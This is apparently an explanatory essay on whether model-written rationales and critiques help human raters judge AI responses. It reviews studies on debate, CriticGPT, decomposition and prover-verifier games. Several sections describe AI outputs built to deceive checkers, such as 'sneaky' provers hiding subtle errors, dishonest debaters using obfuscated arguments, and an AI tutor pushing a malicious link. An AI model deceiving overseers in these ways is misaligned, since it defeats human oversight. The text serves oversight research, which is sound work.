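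One group only made choices and never saw a reason. For them, restricting the learner to the ten named dimensions improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, compared with restricting it to ten random directions. The named dimensions contained a language model's general description of what people care about and nothing about the individual participants, yet this helped a lot when the learner had only 20 choices to learn from. They also predicted at least about as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most, so the gain is not due only to picking high-variation directions.

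The other participants also saw three proposed inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The program computed each inference from the pair and the choice alone, so it added nothing until the participant responded. Some participants could affirm or remove each inference, and others could move it along a five-level scale. The accuracy gains below are relative to the accuracy already reached with the named dimensions.

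| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three affirm-or-remove answers can carry at most 3 bits of information, and three choices among five levels can carry almost 7, but the affirm-or-remove form did better on the dilemmas. The groups contained different people, so the comparison is loose, but being able to carry more information doesn't guarantee a more useful answer. The feedback helped most when the learner had seen only a few of the 20 choices, and its advantage shrank towards the end.

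In the film study, people who affirmed or removed inferences preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one made without their feedback, and rated its predictions as more accurate. But it predicted the held-back choices no better than the other summary did. Asking raters whether they like the rationales may therefore not show whether the rationales improve prediction.

None of this shows that the approach works on pairs of chatbot answers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed without recruiting any raters. The named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between those answers, against about 15% for dilemmas and films. They included conciseness, clarity, depth and sustainability, but not factual accuracy, so a learner restricted to them could not directly represent the objection to Response A's date. *FaST* (2025) uses a similar idea for individual users with limited data.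 It has a model score responses on named features, such as humour, and fits a reward model for each user to those scores. It too depends on the model naming the right features.

### More accurate labels can add less

The goal so far has been to learn a rater's values. Often a developer instead wants to know which response is really better, and already has a model's verdict. The human judgement is then useful to the extent that it adds information beyond that verdict, and a rater's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds.

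Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, split human accuracy into two rates. The correction rate is how often the human is right on items the model gets wrong, and the other is how often the human is right on items the model also gets right. Multiplying the correction rate by the model's error rate gives what they call the opportunity, the share of all items on which a human answer could correct the model.

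The figures in this example are invented. Each response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, errors are equally common in both directions, and the model is right 70% of the time. Unassisted raters are also right 70% of the time, both on items the model gets right and on items it gets wrong. Assisted raters, who see the model's rationale, are right on 95% of the items the model gets right and 28.3% of those it gets wrong, or 75% overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.283).

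| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Accuracy where the model is right | 70% | 95% |
| Correction rate | 70% | 28.3% |
| Share of all items on which the rater could correct the model | 21% | 8.5% |
| Information in the label alone | 0.119 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Information beyond the model's verdict | 0.100 bits | 0.071 bits |

Let h(p) denote the entropy, in bits, of a two-way outcome with probability p. Before seeing a label, the developer has one bit of uncertainty about which response is better. A label that is right 70% of the time reduces this to h(0.70) = 0.881 bits, so the label alone provides 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits of information. A label from the assisted raters, who are right 75% of the time, provides 1 − h(0.75) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

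For the information beyond the verdict, the calculation is

I(truth; label | verdict) = H(label | verdict) − H(label | truth, verdict)

The first term is how unpredictable the label is to someone who knows the verdict. An unassisted rater and the model are both right on 49% of items (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%, and the first term is h(0.58) = 0.981 bits. The second term is how unpredictable the label remains once the truth is also known. Only the rater's own error is left, so this term is h(0.70) = 0.881 bits. The difference is 0.100 bits.

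An assisted rater agrees with the model far more often. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 of items and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.717 = 0.215, so they agree on 88% of items, and h(0.88) is 0.529. The second term is now a weighted average over the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong: 0.7 × h(0.95) + 0.3 × h(0.283), or 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.3 × 0.860 = 0.458. The difference is 0.071 bits.

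The assisted labels are more accurate, but they add almost 30% less to what the developer already had, because much of their accuracy comes from the model's own judgments, which the person repeats. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where one form of assistance raised overall accuracy while the correction rate fell.

Whether this loss matters depends on what the developer does with the labels. A developer who discards the verdicts and trains on one human label per pair does better with assisted raters, whose labels are 75% accurate, compared with 70% for unassisted raters. Combining the unassisted labels with the verdicts wouldn't close that gap, because when the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

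But the developer at least knows which items those are. When the rater and the model agree, they are right 84% of the time if the rater is unassisted. If the rater is assisted, they are right only 76% of the time, and the developer can't distinguish their shared mistakes from the correct labels. If a perfectly reliable expert settled every disagreement, the unassisted labels would end up 91% accurate and the assisted ones 78.5%, but the expert would have to review 42% of the items with unassisted raters and 12% with assisted ones.

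## When is checking a rationale easier than comparing two responses?

Checking a rationale saves time only if the rater can skip part of the comparison. A rater who reads both Pisa answers closely and then checks the date has done more work than one who just compared them. Going straight to one sentence is faster, but the main risk is that the rater may never read the rest.

### What makes a claim easy to check

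The rater can safely skip more of the comparison when the rationale's claim meets four conditions. The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. It has to be local, so that the rater can check it against a sentence or a test result instead of a whole response. The rater has to have the evidence at hand. And the claim has to be decisive, so that if it is true, the preference more or less follows.

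| Claim in the rationale | What the rater has to look at | Does it settle the preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Response A gives the wrong completion date | One sentence and an encyclopaedia entry | Only if Response B has no worse mistake |
| Response A's code fails a test | One test result | Usually, if the user needs working code and Response B's code passes |
| Response A misquotes a passage | The quotation and the original | If the user relies on the quotation |
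| Response B has a friendlier tone | Both responses | If the user cares about tone |
| Response B is more balanced | Both responses, and the views they could have included | Often, on a contested topic |
| Response B is better overall | Everything | Yes, because this is the preference itself |

The claims that are easiest to check tend to help the least in deciding which response is better. A rater can confirm in seconds that Response A contains the year 1272, but that fact is almost no help in choosing between the responses. The claim "Response B is better overall" would fully decide the choice, but checking it means doing the whole comparison.

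A rationale writer can tie a vague claim to a specific passage by quoting it. "Response A calls the user's question silly" is much easier to check than "Response A is unfriendly", though one rude phrase may not represent the whole answer. Quoting helps less with claims about balance, because they are often about what a response leaves out, and a reader can't confirm from a single sentence that an argument is missing.

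Access to evidence matters even when raters check single facts. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters did their own online research and checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence. The study used sentences instead of whole responses because trustworthy labels were easier to collect for sentences.

### A simple cost model

Let T be the time a rater needs to read and compare both responses. Let n be the number of claims in the rationale and t the time per check. Validation also has a less visible cost, because the rationale may omit a fault that would have changed the preference. Let p be how much more often validation gives the wrong preference than a full comparison does, and let L be the cost of one wrong preference, expressed in minutes of rater time. Validation is the better choice when

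n × t + p × L < T

In the examples below, L is 60 minutes. The 2.4 minutes per check come from Jain and colleagues' raters, and the 50 minutes for code are loosely based on the review times McAleese and colleagues reported. The other numbers are invented.

| Case | Comparing (T) | Checking (n × t) | Omitted faults (p × L) | Validation in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pisa answers, reliable rationale writer | 12 min | 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 min | 5% × 60 = 3 min | 7.8 min |
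| Pisa answers, writer that often overlooks worse mistakes | 12 min | 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 min | 20% × 60 = 12 min | 16.8 min |
| Two long programs, one failing test | 50 min | 1 × 5 = 5 min | 20% × 60 = 12 min | 17 min |
| Two short emails, a claim about tone | 2 min | 1 × 2 = 2 min | 5% × 60 = 3 min | 5 min |

For the Pisa answers, validation stops being worthwhile once p passes 12%. For the programs, it is worthwhile even at 20%, because a full comparison takes so long. For the emails, it is never worthwhile, because the rater has to read both to judge the tone and might as well choose the better one.

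Validating a rationale can be faster than a full comparison and still give the wrong preference. One example is the earlier case where Response B also has the wrong architect and the wrong height. The rater confirms the date in 4.8 minutes and picks Response B. A full comparison would have taken 12 minutes and shown that Response A was better. In the first row of the table, validation gives the wrong preference on 5 more pairs per 100 than full comparison does. The team saves 720 minutes of rater time on those 100 pairs and loses the equivalent of 300 minutes to the extra wrong labels, for a net saving of 420 minutes.

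That calculation treats every wrong label as equally harmful. If the rationale writer regularly overlooks the same kind of fault, the five wrong labels all push the reward model in the same direction, and counting each as 60 minutes probably understates the harm.

### True reasons and missing reasons

A rationale helps a rater check whether its stated reason is true, but not whether it leaves out an important reason. If the reason is that Response A gives the wrong date, the rater only has to check that date. To confirm that Response B contains nothing worse, the rater has to check every statement in Response B.

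Spot checks can easily miss an error. If Response B makes twelve factual statements and one is wrong, a rater who checks three at random has a one in four chance of finding it. Checking all twelve at 2.4 minutes each would take almost 29 minutes, more than twice as long as the comparison that validation was meant to replace.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered the same difficulty in experiments where two people argued for opposite answers in front of a judge. A dishonest debater could create a misleading overall impression using only correct claims, so an opponent who had to dispute one particular claim had no false claim to dispute. They therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything said so far. Asking raters for their preference separately from their view of the rationale serves much the same purpose, but only if the rater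 knows enough about both responses to answer.

A team could also ask the rationale writer for the worst fault in each response. This gives the rater a reason to look at Response B but adds one or two checks. It can't reveal a fault the writer misses.

### Do explanations help only when people can verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines why explanations of AI advice so often fail to improve people's decisions. It argues that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. Here, "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

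Checking a rationale can be like checking a path drawn through a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly trace it. A valid path confirms that there is a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a false rationale doesn't show that the preference it supports is wrong.

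In another version, the maze has three exits, and the AI says which is nearest. A path to that exit shows that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three, although they didn't test this. A preference between two responses is much closer to this second maze, because a rationale that covers only Response A doesn't show that it is better than Response B.

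They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation didn't allow verification in 24 of these. In 21 of the 24, the team of person and AI failed to do better than either member alone. In the other three, the team did better than either alone, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the team did better than either member alone.

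The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the outcomes were published, and some studies could have been classified differently. For example, written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents count as unverifiable in one study, while interactive rationales for a similar-sounding task count as verifiable in another. Fok and Weld also admit that their theory may look self-evident. Its practical value depends on predicting which explanations people can verify, and the table doesn't test that.

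Another objection is that an explanation can expose a bad decision even if it can't confirm a good one. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but think it is rare, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

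The theory fits matters of taste less well. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on human groups between tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as mathematical puzzles, and tasks that call for aesthetic or evaluative judgement. Judging which response has a friendlier tone is the second kind of task, so there is no correct answer for a rater to verify with an explanation. A rationale might still help a rater notice a difference in tone that they turn out to care about. The passengers who judged simulated drives for Basu and colleagues thought that questions about individual features helped them compare the drives, even though they had no correct answer to verify.

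Even perfect verification has limited value if the AI is seldom right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 50% accuracy and an AI with 10% accuracy whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and does the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

If local claims are easier to check, breaking a hard question into small ones should help people answer it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with known answers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into subtasks, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. Human raters answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

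The researchers used only the questions the model was least confident about, which left 122 for the final test. The percentages below are for the majority answer among several raters, and the deception row combines three small datasets.

| Task | Questions | Unassisted raters | With subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up and combine) | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
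| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly logic and reasoning) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Deception detection | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

The gains of 10, 25 and 18 points amount to two questions out of 20, four out of 16 and two out of 11. Overall, people did worse with the method than without it.

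FACTS Search is the most convincing success. Its questions require chaining several facts together, for example to find a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. Raters can look up each fact separately, and they received nearly half of the subtasks. The result beat both the unassisted raters and the model.

The QuALITY gain is much weaker evidence about human checking, because only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people and the final accuracy was the same as the model's alone. Xu and colleagues credit the decomposition with focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the model's answers mostly replaced those of the raters, who had been less accurate.

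On deception detection, raters had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The paper's introduction gives the change in accuracy as zero points, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero, with all 17 answers wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the reason that mattered was missing. A person could have checked all ten answers, found them correct, and learned nothing about the link.

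Xu and colleagues conclude that splitting a question into subtasks helps when the subtasks are independent, and hurts when the answer depends on combining them or on expertise that crowdworkers lack. The GPQA questions often needed several pieces of chemistry knowledge at once. On some, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong final answer.

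It is unclear how much the raters relied on the model. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to each subtask, but in their analysis they say the raters worked without seeing those answers. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about rationales, because the raters were answering questions rather than validating reasons for a preference.

### Long arguments with a flaw that is hard to find

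A long rationale can meet the first three conditions at every step and still be impractical to check. Suppose a rationale claims that Response B solves a physics problem correctly and supports this with thirty specific, local steps. At 2.4 minutes a step, checking them all takes 72 minutes. If one step is wrong, checking five at random finds it only one time in six.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their experiments, a dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a long argument in which nearly every step was correct. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say where the argument failed. To a judge, this looked very much like someone vaguely insisting that an honest argument must contain a mistake.

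Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is known not to be prime. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of the two claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is the harder problem. They found arguments with the same structure for all the physics questions they studied, and those were harder to tell from honest ones.

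A short argument isn't always available. An expert may know from experience that an answer is right, using concepts that a layperson doesn't have, and an argument that the layperson could follow may be enormous. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about thirty steps with less than half of the structure filled in. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that the version of a computation that a human can judge may be too long to produce, even when the version that an AI can judge is short.

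Spot checks work on arguments that can survive a few mistakes. If a thirty-step argument fails only when at least ten steps are wrong, five random checks of a failed argument would find a wrong step at least 89% of the time. A rationale that lists several independent faults in Response A is closer to this kind of argument than a single chain of deductions is. The risk of missing a fatal mistake hardly arises with a one-sentence rationale about a date, but it could with rationales about proofs, long programs or scientific analysis.

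### Training a model to be easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make the text itself easier to check. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would have been most useful.

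Their alternative uses two models. A large prover writes solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power scores them. In each round the researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. They then trained the prover, telling it at random to be either helpful or "sneaky", which meant writing a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The prover's reward was

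R = c × h × V if V is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here V is the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The variable c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gives the helpful prover a reward of 0.8. An incorrect solution with the same V gives the helpful prover a reward of −0.8 and the sneaky prover a reward of 0.8. The next round's verifier trains on the new solutions, including incorrect ones that the previous verifier scored highly.

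The sneaky solutions became subtle. One from a late round calculates how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough. The rest of the working follows correctly from that error.

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds per solution and a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and were correct considerably more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

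The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. Verifier size also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

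Kirchner and colleagues suggest extending the method to human preference data, but training requires labels showing which answers are correct, and preference pairs often lack them. A team without such labels might instead reward a rationale writer whenever raters accept its rationales. The most similar version in these experiments rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct. In the same flawed pilot, that version did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

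## Do model-written critiques help raters find flaws?

A critique is the easiest model-written reason to validate, because the rater only has to check whether the response has the stated fault. For the Pisa pair, a critique of Response A might read, "The completion date should be 1372," with no claim about Response B.

McAleese and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. The flaw is easy to miss without help, but CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named folder would pass the check. A rater can confirm this with a path such as "/safedir_old/notes.txt", which the function would wrongly accept.

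Another of CriticGPT's criticisms was that the function opens files only for reading, though the user never asked to write to them. This is true of the code, but it is hardly a fault. So even when rating a single response, the rater has to judge whether a true observation matters.

### Flaws in summaries

In the early experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They were asked to write down every fault they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could copy any of them into their answer with a click. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

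The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of contractors' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
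| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The hidden flaws are the best test, because the people who wrote those summaries knew what was wrong with them and could judge the contractors' critiques. Even with help from model-written critiques, contractors missed more than half of these flaws. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but contractors wrote more critiques, so they probably wrote more invalid ones too. If the shares and the counts cover the same critiques, invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

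The largest increases were in minor faults and reported omissions, but contractors also found a greater number of serious faults. The critiques didn't save them time. In an earlier trial, contractors spent 6.3 minutes on a summary with either no critiques or eight, but found 0.74 faults with none and 1.31 with eight. With four critiques, they spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06 faults.

The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of contractors it was helping, so it may mostly have reminded them of flaws they would have caught if they had been more careful. Saunders and colleagues also concede that the summaries weren't very hard to judge, which limited how much the critiques could help.

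### What a model can detect but not explain

A model might be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to show a person why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues used two methods to choose between two summaries by the same model. One kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a fault. The other had the model critique each summary, asked a person how severe each fault was, and kept the summary with the milder fault. People then judged the quality of the summaries each method kept.

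Choosing summaries by the model's own estimate gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap didn't shrink as the models got larger. The estimate may partly reflect things that no one could point to as a fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless contractor's writing style and mark the summary down for it. On two artificial tasks, adding numbers and answering reading questions, the critiques did better than the estimate. The researchers suspect this is because a program with access to the right answers had checked the critiques.

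Besides their critic models, McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these predictors was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A team that used such predictions to decide which responses need a critique could therefore miss many bugs.

### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

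Training a model to critique code requires people who can tell good critiques from bad ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractors then scored three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug.

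The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and that this weakened the reward model.

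McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on inserted bugs and on natural ones. The natural bugs came from programs that an earlier rater had marked down while describing a clear problem. They were milder than the inserted bugs and easier to find. Since a person had already caught each one, this set can't show how many natural bugs that people normally miss would be found by a critic.

On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller on natural bugs:

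| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | How often raters preferred it to a contractor's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

(OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the public announcement, also gives a figure of 63%, but that one compares CriticGPT's critiques with ChatGPT's.)

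Contractors in the teams started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them, which fits the table, where teams had fewer invented bugs than the model alone but no better coverage. The margins of error on 62.8% and 60.4% overlap, so there is no clear sign that raters preferred the teams' critiques to the model's.

The contractors may also have been easier to beat than the best reviewers. McAleese and colleagues believe some people could outperform the models. They think the contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries involved.

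### Real faults and invented ones

A critic that makes more comments finds more bugs, but it also invents more. CriticGPT has a setting that controls this. The program forces the model to keep quoting passages of the code and commenting on them, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4, before m is added for each comment. If m is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. If m is 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best preference data. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

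Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give a rule for when a comment is worth showing to a person. Its value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, catching a real bug saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct saves an average of 24 − 5 − 2 = 17 minutes. One that is 30% likely to be correct loses 3 minutes (9 − 5 − 7 = −3), so the team should hide it. The break-even point is 37.5%.

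For preference data, a comment helps only if it stops the rater from choosing the wrong response. If Response A is already clearly worse, pointing out another fault in it doesn't help, and the comment that is 80% likely to be correct now loses 7 minutes on net. A critic that finds every fault would waste much of a rater's time on pairs like that.

Raters can remove invented faults only if they recognise them. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points off, and 55% when it was four points off. If the same pattern holds for invented faults in critiques, raters will miss many of the plausible ones, though they will catch absurd ones more often.

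A critic could also review the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged critiques of critiques. It suggests that this helped because each further level draws attention away from details and towards general principles of evaluation. The "/safedir" comment is easy to check for almost the opposite reason, so it would be worth testing whether people who judge at that level still notice an invented detail.

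### From finding faults to preferring a response

Raters who find more faults in each response don't necessarily choose better between them. Saunders and colleagues originally wanted to test that choice directly, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved the accuracy of a single rater's comparisons, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough that it could have been noise. Comparisons did get faster. They gave up on this design because it needed too much labelling. Under this design, a rater who noticed a fault that all five others had missed would also have counted as wrong.

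McAleese and colleagues used a better standard of correctness, which was whether code passed its tests. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them pick the passing solution. The researchers think the comparison was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to get a suitable pair but only one critique per solution. They also used an early critic without the search described above. A stronger critic might do better, but this is their only direct test of whether critiques help people choose between two responses, which is the judgement a preference label records.

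Critiques change how people rate a single response. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response with the critique and, in 24% of cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check of "flawless" responses without critiques, a second person lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% figure covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

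Lower ratings don't change a preference, however, if both responses' ratings fall by the same amount. In the summary experiment, critiques lowered the average rating of model-written summaries by 0.7 points. If a team shows critiques of Response A only, A's rating could fall that much merely because A received more scrutiny. Showing critiques of both responses doesn't fully solve this, since a critic may be better at finding faults in one kind of answer, and a longer answer contains more to criticize.

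How serious each flaw is also matters. Saunders and colleagues gave their model pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and had it pick the honest one. Choosing by the model's estimate of whether a summary had any flaw worked better than choosing by how helpful the best critique of that summary seemed. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score gave too much weight to nitpicks.

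Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked professional translators to mark errors in German translations and then score each translation out of 100. When the translators started with a GPT-4-based system's error marks, which they could change, they ended with 1.6 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.5 when they started from scratch. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7, while time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

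The researchers also slipped in translations containing a nonsensical phrase that the system was set not to mark. Each translator saw both the version with the phrase and the original.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the nonsensical phrase | 56% | 71% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |

Assisted translators marked the planted fault more often but ranked the two versions correctly less often, perhaps because one more error matters less to someone who already sees several. The planted fault lowered the average score by 23 points with assistance and by 27 without. These errors were crude and the translators scored the versions separately, so the result may not apply to preference pairs.

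People also agree more readily that a fault exists than on how much it matters. McAleese and colleagues found the highest agreement on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. When contractors chose the better of two critiques, agreement was low for poor code from real use and significantly higher for code with an inserted bug that they had been told about. In a study of summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that people agreed about 75% of the time on which answer was better, and no more often on which critique was more helpful.

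### Newer critics and working reviewers

Results from an experiment with professional developers were less favourable than the CriticGPT results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some started from a review that GPT-4 had written without special training. They reported 11.8 issues on average, against 7.7 for those who worked alone, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the planted problems, so developers who started from one found few more.

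The extra issues from GPT-4 were also minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave them an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. One planted problem that GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. In another condition, the developers reviewing the code received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem, and they kept nearly all of it. They still took as long as those working alone, because they had to find and check each problem in the code.

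More recent critics can search a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it was given only the proposed change, and that access to the rest of the code reduced them and helped it catch more critical issues. Further training on code review improved the results. They accept missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. For automated checks during model training, where no person has to read each comment, they accept more false alarms to catch more bugs.

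Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. That suggests many comments were useful, but a developer may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment, or ignore a correct warning. There was also no comparison group of developers working without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Developers seem to like model-written code reviews. In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented a model-written review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference is useful for designing tools, but it doesn't show whether developers found more bugs.

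With newer models, a comparison with unassisted raters may also be too easy a test, since a rater could ask the model for its assessment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which structured assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over talking freely with the model they were evaluating. The researchers knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten free conversation with a modern frontier model. Raters using a critique tool for preference data should therefore have to outperform both unaided raters and raters with an ordinary chat window.

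## What happens to human judgement when the model's reasons are wrong?

A rater who reads a false rationale can judge less accurately than one who reads none. Suppose the rationale writer mixes up the dates in the Pisa pair and writes, "Response A is better because Response B dates the tower's completion to 1372, when the correct year is 1272." A rater working alone might have looked up the year, or preferred Response B for some other reason. A rater who trusts the rationale records "A", and the dataset gains a wrong label along with a false reason that a person approved. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means following the model where it is wrong.

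### Explanations make people agree more

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They saw a recommended answer from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, it was a written argument, which is much closer to a rationale.

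On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. They often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

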